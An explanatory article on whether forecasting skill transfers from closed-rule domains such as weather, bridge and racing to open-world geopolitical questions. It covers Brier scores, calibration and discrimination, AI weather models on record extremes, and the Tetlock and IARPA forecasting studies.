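# Does Forecasting Skill in Closed-Rule Domains Transfer to Open-World Questions?

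## What is a closed-rule domain, and how is forecasting skill measured?

A probability forecast is a number that a person or machine assigns to an event before anyone knows the outcome, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 12% chance that a government falls this year. Meteorologists were experimenting with such numbers by the 1920s, and bookmakers and insurers depend on them. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting testable predictions about politics and economics from experts. In later geopolitical tournaments, the organisers selected a small group of the most accurate forecasters, called superforecasters.

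AI forecasters have now matched the best human forecasters, or nearly. An AI forecaster is a language model that gives probabilities for future events, either alone or inside a system that searches for news and combines several forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that these systems equal or beat top human performance on "traditional" forecasting questions, and that the open problem is how their performance declines on other kinds of questions. On traditional questions, the gap between AI and human forecasters is small. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) concluded that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, while Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, still found professionals ahead by a statistically insignificant margin.

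A forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known and people agree on what it was, so test questions tend to resolve soon and leave little room for dispute. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used an automated system to write 1,499 questions and resolve them several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions it produces are verifiable and unambiguous. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, built part of their test from templates, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Their horizons, meaning the time between a forecast and the date that settles its question, range from seven days to ten years. The ten-year questions from 2024 will not resolve until 2034, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About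 ForecastBench* (2026) complains that the questions resolved so far lean toward short horizons and plentiful data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells human forecasts, but the dates support its point about horizons.

People often consult AI forecasters about other kinds of questions. In July 2026 Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked two commercial systems for the probability of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement was putting money and energy into such a treaty, remained hopeful, reasoning that the question was probably outside what the systems are good at. A good score on questions about protests in Niger doesn't show whether that reasoning was sound. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes making forecasts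 as easy to get as a web search, with "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" as a sample query. It also concedes that base rates, meaning how often a given kind of event has happened in comparable past cases, are least useful on some of the most important questions. Governments are interested too. The Harvard Kennedy School reported on a 2026 conference session about how policymakers can use forecasting as AI nears the level of the best human forecasters.

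To find out whether skill on the testable questions transfers to the others, we need a way to tell the two kinds apart and a measure of skill that means the same thing for both.

### Closed and open questions

A closed-rule domain, or bounded domain, is a field with a known set of outcomes, a stable process that produces them, many similar cases and quick feedback. Standard examples are sport, card games and daily weather. An open-world question is about an event that has few close precedents and whose causes, and sometimes possible outcomes, nobody can specify in advance. Questions in closed-rule domains also usually have clear settlement, meaning that everyone will agree on the answer once the outcome is known.

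These features can come apart, so it helps to take them one at a time.

| | Known outcomes | Stable process | Similar past cases | Feedback | Clear settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess game | Win, draw or loss | Fixed rules; players' strength changes slowly | Millions of recorded games | Hours | Yes |
| Football match | Win, draw or loss | Fixed rules; squads change every season | Thousands a year | A day or so | Yes |
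| Rain tomorrow | Rain or no rain | Fixed physics; the climate drifts slowly | Decades of daily records | A day | Yes, given a gauge and a threshold |
| National election | Usually a short list of candidates or parties | In part; voters, parties and polling change | A few dozen per country at most | Weeks to years | Usually |
| Coup in a given country | Coup or no coup, though coups take many forms | Weakly | Hundreds worldwide, few of them close matches | Months to years | Often open to dispute |
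| Date of human-level AI | A date or never, for an event without an agreed description | No | None | Years to decades | Only after someone fixes a definition |

Chess is the only entry in the table that is literally closed, with a rulebook that covers everything. Weather has no rulebook, but it belongs near the same end of the table because the atmosphere obeys the same physics every day, the possible outcomes are clear, and a daily rain forecast can be checked 365 times a year. Elections are in the middle. The candidates and date are public and the count usually settles the result, but a country may have held only a dozen elections under conditions even roughly like today's. For coups, even whether one happened can be unclear, since a president may resign after a visit from the generals.

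The date of human-level AI does badly on every feature, including the one that is easiest to overlook, whether the outcome can be settled without dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the expert surveys, crowd platforms, compute models and scenario exercises that produce such dates, and notes that they differ in their definitions, assumptions and outputs, so two forecasts of "the date" may refer to different events. Careful wording can fix this. For example, whether a named model will reach a given score on a named test by December is a question about AI with two outcomes, a short wait and an undisputed answer. Test designers can write questions that settle quickly and clearly, but they cannot change how stable the underlying process is or how many precedents exist.

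Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), arrived at similar features after long disagreeing about expert intuition, whose failures Kahneman had studied while Klein studied its successes. They agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and an adequate opportunity to learn those cues. Chess, bridge and poker meet these conditions, but in their view long-term political forecasting does not. They also found that some tasks within a profession can meet the conditions while others do not. Weather forecasters do better on routine temperature and rain than on hail, and auditors who are expert on accounts receivable may do much less well on signs of fraud.

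Forecasting in a closed domain can still be hard. Kahneman and Klein class poker as a regular environment although every hand involves luck. Skilled players choose favourable bets, but some of those bets still lose. Some open-world questions, on the other hand, are easy. For example, almost anyone could estimate the chance that a stable democracy will suffer a coup by Friday.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) explains more exactly what goes wrong in open-ended domains by separating the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which they predict. An environment is "kind" if the two settings match apart from random noise, and "wicked" if they differ systematically. In the paper's running example, a personnel manager uses a test to select job candidates but never sees how low scorers would have performed, because the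 firm didn't hire them. In another version, the local university lowers its admission standards, which changes the pool of applicants, but the manager still relies on the old relation between scores and performance. Larger samples of the same experience help against noise but may not correct either error.

Hogarth and colleagues treat kindness as a matter of degree. They note that a noisy kind environment can be harder to predict than a mildly wicked one, and that change does no harm if the past reveals its pattern, as it does with the seasons. "Stable process" in the table above should therefore be read broadly, to include any process whose past cases carry the information needed to predict the new one. A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive doesn't meet this condition, because it goes beyond the range of everything observed so far.

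### The Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not game. At the time, Brier complained, forecasters often had to choose between ignoring the scoring system and letting it "do the forecasting" for them. The remedy was to square the gap between the stated probability $f$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and to average over all $N$ forecasts:

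$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong answer every time scores 1, and saying 50% to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's own version added the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so its scale ran from 0 to 2, and scores on that scale need halving before a comparison with modern ones.)

The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Suppose an event has a true chance $p$ and the forecaster states $q$. The expected score is

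$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when $q = p$ and grows as $q moves away from $p$ in either direction. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If $p$ is the best probability anyone could have reached with the information available at the time, the second term is the event's irreducible uncertainty, and no forecaster can expect a score below it.

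A small example shows what the score mixes together. Take 100 questions, of which 50 turn out "yes", and three forecasters.

- A says 50% to all of them. Every forecast misses by 0.5, and the score is 0.25.
- B says 80% on 50 questions, of which 40 happen, and 20% on the other 50, of which 10 happen. In each half, 40 forecasts miss by 0.2 and 10 miss by 0.8, so the score is (40 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.64) / 50 = 0.16.
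- C sorts the questions into the same two piles as B but says 95% and 5%. Now 40 forecasts in each half miss by 0.05 and 10 miss by 0.95, and the score is (40 × 0.0025 + 10 × 0.9025) / 50 = 0.1825.

B and C know the same things about the world. They differ in how much confidence they claim for it. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score so that this becomes visible, and *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) sets out the formula. One groups the forecasts by stated probability. For a group $k$ of $n_k$ forecasts, let $f_k$ be the stated probability, $o_k$ the share of events that happened, and $\bar{o}$ the share that happened over all questions together. Then

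$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}).$$

The first term is calibration error. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that of the events given 70%, about 70% happen. The middle term is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not; it carries a minus sign because more of it lowers the score. The last term, outcome uncertainty, depends only on the mix of answers. (Weather services usually call calibration "reliability" and the middle term "resolution".)

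| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

A is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between events that happen and events that don't. C discriminates as well as B but incurs a penalty of 0.0225 for overconfidence. Real forecasts are harder to analyze this way because someone has to decide whether 71% and 74% belong in one group. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) reports that researchers agree on what the terms mean but still dispute their exact form.

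C's error is also much easier to correct than A's. Anyone who has seen C's record can read "95%" as "80%" and recover B's forecasts. Brier had already found such a case in a series of 85 rain forecasts, where the observed frequency of rain suggested a relationship with the stated probability, but the forecaster needed to adjust the scale. Making this correction requires a record of settled forecasts, which takes a few months to build for daily rain but may take decades for coups or the effects of a new technology. Until then, a reader cannot tell C from a better-informed forecaster whose 95% forecasts do come true 95% of the time.

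### Why raw scores do not compare across domains

The share of correct answers is the crudest measure of forecasting skill. *Forecast Verification*, a guide by the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, gives a made-up year of daily rain forecasts in which the forecaster is right on 83% of 365 days. Someone who forecast "no rain" every day would have been right on 71% of them, because 260 of the days were dry.

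The Brier score has a similar problem. Suppose only 2% of the events in a domain happen, such as coups in a sample of mostly calm countries. A forecaster who says 2% every time scores 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196. This looks about eight times better than B's 0.16, but it takes no ability to tell which countries are more likely to have a coup. The score comes entirely from the outcome-uncertainty term, which is 0.25 when half the events happen and shrinks toward zero as they become rare.

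Rescaling a score can make it easier to read, but the score still depends on which questions were asked. ForecastBench publishes an index on which an infallible oracle earns 100 and a forecaster who always says 50% earns 50, as Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* A forecaster who gives 68.9% to every event that happens and 31.1% to every event that does not would score 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. To show how questions differ in difficulty, Harford contrasts whether Scotland will be independent by the end of the month with the harder question of whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. ForecastBench tries to adjust statistically for such differences.

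The standard remedy in meteorology is the skill score, the proportional improvement over a simple reference forecast, usually the base rate:

$$\text{skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the forecaster}}{\text{Brier score of the reference}}$$

A skill score of 0 means no improvement on the reference, 1 means perfection, and a negative value means that the user would have done better with the base rate. In the example above, A has a skill score of 0, B of 0.36 and C of 0.27. In the 2% domain, a forecaster might face 1,000 questions, of which 20 resolve yes. The forecaster gives 40 of them a 25% probability, and 10 of those resolve yes. The other 10 events are among the remaining 960 questions, which get about 1% each. Finding half of all the coups in 4% of the cases is a real achievement, but the Brier score falls only from 0.0196 to 0.0174, a change too small to notice in most published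 averages. The skill score is 0.11.

The skill score is unstable on small samples, as the Joint Working Group warns, and the rarer the event, the more cases it needs. It can also overstate a forecaster's skill when someone pools unlike questions. Suppose 500 questions from the 2% domain are pooled with 500 from a domain where half the events happen. The base rate of the mixture is 26%, and forecasting 26% every time gives a Brier score of 0.1924. A forecaster who knows only which domain each question comes from, and says 2% or 50%, gets 0.1348. That is a skill score of 0.30, close to C's, even though this forecaster cannot tell any two questions in the same domain apart. Using each domain's own base rate as the reference forecast would reduce the skill score to zero.

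A skill score near zero may mean either that the forecaster missed what could be known or that nothing could be known. Outcome uncertainty is 0.25 both for 100 tosses of a fair coin and for 100 questions on whether the day of the month is even, but only the coin's uncertainty is irreducible. Chess, rain and elections presumably fall at different points between these extremes, and nobody knows where most open-world questions fall. A drop in skill from one domain to another is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster's ability failed to transfer. Having other forecasters answer the same questions helps distinguish the two explanations.

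### What might transfer

The claim that a forecaster's skill carries over can mean any of three things.

Transfer may mean that *rank* carries over, so that those who forecast football or rain better than others also forecast elections better. Researchers can check this by giving the same people, or the same AI systems, both sets of questions. This is the weakest claim of practical interest, because a ranking doesn't show how good anyone is. Suppose one forecaster outscores another on rain, and again on rare coups, with 0.0205 against 0.0230 (lower is better). The rank has transferred perfectly, but both have done worse on coups than someone who repeats the base rate. Reports that AI forecasters have matched superforecasters are claims about rank on the questions tested.

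*Calibration* may carry over, so that events given an 80% chance in the new domain still happen about 80% of the time. A forecaster can stay calibrated while losing all discrimination by forecasting the base rate on unfamiliar questions, which is often sensible but requires a base rate to use. Checking calibration also takes many settled forecasts at each level of probability, and open-world questions don't supply them. If no treaty of the kind that Alexander asked about is signed, the forecasts of 1% and 2.2% will score 0.0001 and about 0.0005, and a forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01. All three scores would look excellent, so the outcome would hardly help to choose between the forecasts, though a donor might treat 1% and 10% very differently.

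That donor needs *usable accuracy*, meaning forecasts good enough to act on. The Joint Working Group separates the quality of a forecast from its value to a user. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value, since nobody would have planned otherwise. A forecaster with a better score can also be less useful, as A and C show. If a precaution costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 100, it is worth taking whenever the probability exceeds 10%. Users of A and of B take it on all 100 questions and pay 1,000. A user of C pays 500 to take it on the 50 questions marked 95%, skips it on the 50 marked 5%, and loses another 1,000 from the 10 events that happen among them. C has a much better Brier score than A but costs its user 50% more. If the precaution cost 40 units instead, C would be the more useful, because the user of A would pay 4,000 and the user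 of C 3,000. Whether a forecast is accurate enough to act on depends on the decision as well as on the forecaster.

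## How good are forecasts of weather, sport and games?

Weather forecasters were among the first professionals to attach probabilities to their forecasts every day. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) describes a US programme that began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. A forecast of 30% means a 30% chance that the official gauge will collect at least 0.01 inch of precipitation, so there is little room to argue afterwards about whether it rained.

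### Calibration in rain, bridge and racing

In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed results from operational and experimental programmes in the United States. They concluded that forecasters could give calibrated probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. The forecasters weighed the evidence and chose these probabilities themselves. Their calibration stood out because psychologists in the same period were finding people overconfident at most laboratory tasks.

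Expert bridge players also forecast well. In contract bridge, partners bid for a contract, which is a promise to win at least a stated number of the 13 tricks. For *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), the psychologist Gideon Keren asked tournament players after the bidding how likely the contract was to succeed. The experts' probabilities closely matched the results. The amateurs were overconfident, even though they played by the same rules and learned the result of each deal just as quickly.

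Racetrack odds are a forecast made by a crowd of bettors. A $1 bet at odds of 4 to 1 pays $4 in profit if the horse wins, so it breaks even if the horse wins one race in five, which implies a probability of 20%. The implied probabilities for all the horses in a race add up to more than 100% because the track keeps a share of the money, so analysts scale them down. The economists Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers, in *Explaining the Favorite-Long Shot Bias* (2010), examined more than six million starts by horses in US races between 1992 and 2001. Random bets would have lost about 23% of the money staked. Bets on favourites lost about 5.5%, while bets on horses at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61%.

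The last figure implies a large calibration error. A winning one-dollar bet at exactly 100 to 1 returns 101 dollars. If such bets lose 61% on average, these horses win about one race in 260, while the odds imply one in 101. Racetrack crowds are good at telling strong horses from weak ones, but they greatly overestimate the chances of the weakest. As with rare coups, this error would have little effect on an average Brier score.

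### How a forecaster becomes calibrated

A rain forecaster starts by looking up how often it rains at that place and season, then consults "guidance", a forecast that a computer produces from numerical models and past statistics. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes three experiments in National Weather Service offices, one of which examined the effect of guidance. The forecaster then moves the probability up or down for whatever the guidance seems to have missed. A day later, the forecaster can check the rain gauge and add the result to a tally of what happened after each stated probability.

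The tally becomes informative only after many forecasts. If a forecaster says 70% when rain falls 60% of the time, the error is 10 percentage points. Over 20 such forecasts, chance alone moves the observed share by about 11 points in either direction, which is enough to hide the error. Over 100 forecasts, chance moves it by about 5 points, and the error begins to show. A forecaster who works 220 shifts a year and gives three rain probabilities per shift makes 660 forecasts a year. If a tenth of them are 70%, the first hundred take about 18 months, or somewhat longer because wet days come in runs. Someone who forecast one national election a year, and said 70% every other time, would need 200 years to make 100 such forecasts.

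In bridge, many base rates can be calculated. When a partnership is missing five cards in a suit, the opponents hold them three and two in about 68% of deals, four and one in about 28%, and five and none in about 4%. A contract that depends entirely on a three-two split therefore has about a 68% chance before anyone plays a card. Experts know these figures and have checked their judgment against thousands of deals. We can't tell from Keren's comparison how much of their calibration came from practice, because people with good judgment about probabilities may also be more likely to become experts.

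Racetrack odds can be accurate even if few individual bettors are calibrated. When a horse's odds are too generous, bettors who notice can back it, and their money shortens the odds. This correction stops once the error is smaller than the track's share of the bets. That could be why the bias against favourites persisted, since a bettor who knew about it and backed only favourites would still have lost 5.5%.

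### Calibrated forecasts of close matches

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be poor at picking winners. Suppose a bookmaker covers 1,000 tennis matches between evenly matched players and gives the slight favourite a 55% chance every time. If 550 favourites win and 450 lose, the bookmaker is perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score is 0.2475, hardly better than the 0.25 anyone could get by saying 50%. Another bookmaker covers 1,000 first-round matches between champions and qualifiers, gives the favourite a 95% chance every time, and sees 950 favourites win. This bookmaker is also perfectly calibrated, but has a much better Brier score of 0.0475.

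The second bookmaker may know no more about tennis than the first, since the difference comes from the matches. Calibration therefore doesn't measure the knowledge behind the forecasts of weather forecasters, bridge experts and betting markets.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Since about 2022, researchers have been able to use AI weather models to test forecasting skill outside familiar conditions. These models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather, not the language models discussed above. Traditional physics-based models start from measurements of the current atmosphere and use equations of motion and heat to calculate what follows. The AI models learn from examples how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and they now often beat the physics-based models on average scores. Because researchers control the training examples, they can test how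 well a model forecasts an event unlike any in its training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so the team removed every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This took out a quarter of the data, which ran from 1979 to 2015, and roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. As a control, they trained another version on a dataset of the same size, but removed samples at random so that strong storms remained. They then tested both versions, and a third trained on all the data, on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure falls below 970 hectopascals.

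The full version and the control both predicted the strengthening of these storms fairly well, though they tended to make them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms failed, and the pressures it predicted barely fell below 980, close to the lowest tropical values in its training data. When the researchers started it from a storm that had already passed the 988 threshold, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, it predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

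All three versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of strong ones. Sun and colleagues note that a cyclone's path is mostly determined by large-scale winds, which are not rare. A user who had checked only global accuracy or storm tracks would have had no reason to prefer one version to another.

When the team removed strong storms in the Western Pacific alone from the training data, the model could still forecast strong storms there, evidently because it had learned from the North Atlantic. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific test storms, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. The training data also contained many storms outside the tropics with similarly low pressure, but these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues think this is because the physics differs: heat released by condensing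 water drives tropical cyclones, while temperature contrasts between air masses drive storms further from the equator.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Real record-breaking weather is a less artificial test of AI models than removing storms from their training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which temperature or wind over land broke the 1979–2017 record for that location and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each small grid cell and time separately. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

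Across all cases, the three AI models had smaller wind errors than the physics-based model, and two of them also had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model was more accurate than all three at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. The AI models forecast too few records, and their temperature forecasts were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme values in the training data.

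This weakness did not show in the averages because records are so rare. The comparison covered 244,450 grid cells, with two forecast times a day through a leap year, or about 179 million cases. Roughly one in 1,100 was a heat record. Suppose one model has a typical error of 2.0 degrees on ordinary days and 5.0 on heat records, while another has 2.1 and 3.0. The first model's error on records adds only 0.005 degrees to its average, so it still has the lower error over all cases, about 2.00 degrees against 2.10, even though the second would be better for heatwave warnings.

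### Contrary findings

If forecasts are judged only on days when a record fell, a forecaster who predicts record heat every day never misses a record and is not penalized for false alarms. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues ran further checks that count false alarms, and the physics-based model still did better.

A later paper, co-written by Zhang, makes that conclusion less secure. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the European Centre's physics-based, high-resolution forecast for 2022, scoring the same forecasts in several ways. The physics-based model tended to do better on scores that covered only the observed records, while the AI models generally did better on scores that covered all days but gave weight to the extremes. The ranking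 depended on which mistake the score penalised more, because the AI models mostly missed records and the physics-based model mostly raised false alarms. One of the weighted scores can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, which favours models that rarely forecast records. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply would want roughly the opposite weighting.

Biegert and colleagues also found that the differences in score came mainly from calibration and much less from discrimination. The AI models' forecasts distinguished the more dangerous days from the less dangerous ones, but their temperatures were on the wrong scale, much as forecaster C in the earlier example had good information but gave overconfident numbers. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrects for such errors before comparing models.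 After correction, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. This shows how informative the forecasts could be, but the method calculates the correction from the outcomes of the same forecasts it scores, which forecasters don't have when they must issue a warning.

Much of the dispute also concerns models that give a single number. Engineers train many of them to minimise squared error, which rewards a forecast near the average of the possible outcomes. If the record is 39 degrees and tomorrow is equally likely to bring 34 or 40, the best such forecast is 37, so the model will not predict a new record even if it has the probabilities exactly right. The newer probabilistic models avoid this by producing an ensemble of several dozen possible forecasts. The share of them above a threshold serves as the probability of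 exceeding it.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the European Centre's ensemble for 2022. It also included a version of that ensemble with a standard statistical correction, which is closer to what weather services publish.

| | Brier skill score on heat records, three days ahead | Observed records per record forecast | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
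|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 0 (reference) | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| The same, statistically corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | about 0.97 | 9–17% |

A value of 1 is ideal in the middle column. The physics-based ensemble gave heat records too little probability, so about three happened for every two its forecasts implied. The statistical correction overshot and gave them too much. Both AI models were close to calibrated on events hotter than anything in the local record since 1979, although Zhang and colleagues had found AI models weakest on such events.

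The size of this advantage depends on the data used to check the forecasts. Most grid cells have no thermometer, so researchers rely on reconstructions of the weather that combine measurements with a physical model, and two widely used reconstructions disagree about records. For 2022, one contains 795,818 heat records and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. The table uses the reconstruction on which the developers had fine-tuned the AI models. When the forecasts were checked against the other reconstruction, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. Even so, 50–52% of the records at the stations were hotter than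 every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 cyclones. WeatherNext 2, which the paper calls FGN, gave better location forecasts than the European Centre's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared in 2025. But it underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Part of this error probably comes from the AI models' training data, a reconstruction of past weather that also understates cyclone winds.

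Even a cyclone's path is difficult to forecast when it is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they use "unprecedented" to mean different things. A July afternoon may be the hottest in 40 years for one grid cell but ordinary for a place 200 kilometres to the south. The training data for a global network include many afternoons that hot, and FourCastNet's success in applying what it learned from another ocean suggests that the network can use them. A training set without strong tropical storms contains nothing comparable to a Category 5 cyclone. Wessel and colleagues say that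 their results do not rule out failures beyond the training data. Those results also cover only a single year and only temperature, which changes smoothly from place to place, unlike rain or cyclone winds.

### What the conditions explain

People can give well-calibrated probabilities when they make the same kind of judgment many times, start from good base rates and soon learn the result. Weather forecasters and bridge experts did so without unusual mathematical tools. It is still unknown which of these conditions matters most, because forecasts of rain and bridge meet all of them. Elections and wars differ from rain in nearly every one, so a forecaster's worse record there could be due to slow feedback, scarce precedents or changing causes.

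Keren's amateurs show that stable rules and quick answers are not enough for good forecasts. The FourCastNet experiment comes closer to isolating one condition, because it removed only the close precedents and kept the physics, the test storms and the amount of training data the same. Forecasts of storm strength then failed, while forecasts of ordinary weather were as good as before. This is good evidence that precedents matter for one neural network and one kind of storm. A human forecaster without precedents might reason from theory or from cases in other fields, and whether that works has to be checked against the record of geopolitical forecasting.

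## How good are forecasts of geopolitical events?

The two best-known studies of geopolitical forecasting had different results. Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock collected predictions from professional experts on politics and economics. The experts were overconfident and often less accurate than simple statistical rules. Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock helped lead a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence services, and their probabilities were about as well calibrated as those of weather forecasters. But the volunteers were trained, were scored regularly and predicted events less far ahead, so their better results don't prove that they were better forecasters than the experts.

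### Two decades of expert predictions

Tetlock published the first study in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the study drew on about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects ranging from the stability of multi-ethnic states to the risk of war between countries. In the basic format, which Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, the expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The main forecasts looked one, three or five years ahead. In 1988, for example, Tetlock asked whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev.

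In a later paper, *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and colleagues recall that the experts struggled to do better on their own subjects than experts from other fields did. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that someone who predicted that the recent past would continue would have done better than the experts, and that more sophisticated statistical models did far better. Tetlock used terms from an essay by Isaiah Berlin, calling experts who explained everything with one big idea hedgehogs and those who pieced together many small ideas foxes. The foxes had better calibration and discrimination than the hedgehogs.

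Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done, and the economist Bryan Caplan argued that Tetlock himself had been too hard on them. The experts lost to a rule that extends the recent past, but such a rule is hard to beat. Most governments survive the year and growth usually stays near its average, so the rule already contains a good base rate. The betting market on American football barely beats a similar rule.

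The experts also had little chance to learn. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) points out that they had no reward for accuracy, no training in using probabilities, little practice and no quick, clear feedback. The later tournament offered all four to at least some of its forecasters.

### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

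The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, paid five university-based groups to compete at forecasting geopolitical events. Each group recruited its own forecasters and submitted a combined probability for every open question each day. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won so clearly that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups after two years. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019) that the project collected more than a million forecasts on over 500 events.

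IARPA wrote the questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012, who would win Taiwan's presidential election, and whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt within eight weeks. The average question stayed open for a little under four months. Forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked, and leaderboards showed their Brier scores. The project paid them $150 to $250 a year regardless of accuracy, yet most spent several hours a week forecasting.

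Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. Their average score was 0.30 on Brier's original scale, or 0.15 on the scale used here. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.53, or about 0.27, so the volunteers' error was about 43% lower than that of blind guessing. Their advantage over forecasts based on base rates would be smaller, because the dramatic events that such questions ask about usually don't happen.

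Moore and colleagues checked the calibration of 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 ordinary volunteers, excluding superforecasters, made on 344 questions over three years. On average, the volunteers gave their likeliest outcome a probability of 65.4%, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time. This gap of about 2 percentage points is smaller than the average of 9 in a review of earlier studies, most of which did not involve forecasting. The volunteers were much less well calibrated when they claimed complete certainty, which they did in about 8% of forecasts, and they were wrong in about one in six of those.

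Moore and colleagues liken this record to that of the rain forecasters whom Murphy and Winkler studied in the 1970s. The rain forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.13, and the volunteers scored 0.14 in the last week of each question and 0.10 on the last day. The comparison is loose because Moore and colleagues don't state which Brier scale they use, the base rates probably differ, and a volunteer in the last week of a question had often followed the story for months. The evidence that the volunteers were well calibrated is stronger than the evidence that geopolitical events are as predictable as the next day's rain.

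The volunteers were also well calibrated from the outset, and those with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. This casts some doubt on the idea that people become calibrated through long feedback. Moore and colleagues still suspect that regular feedback mattered, but they couldn't test this because everyone in the study received it. The website may also have helped, because it made forecasters give a probability to every possible outcome and checked that the total came to 100%.

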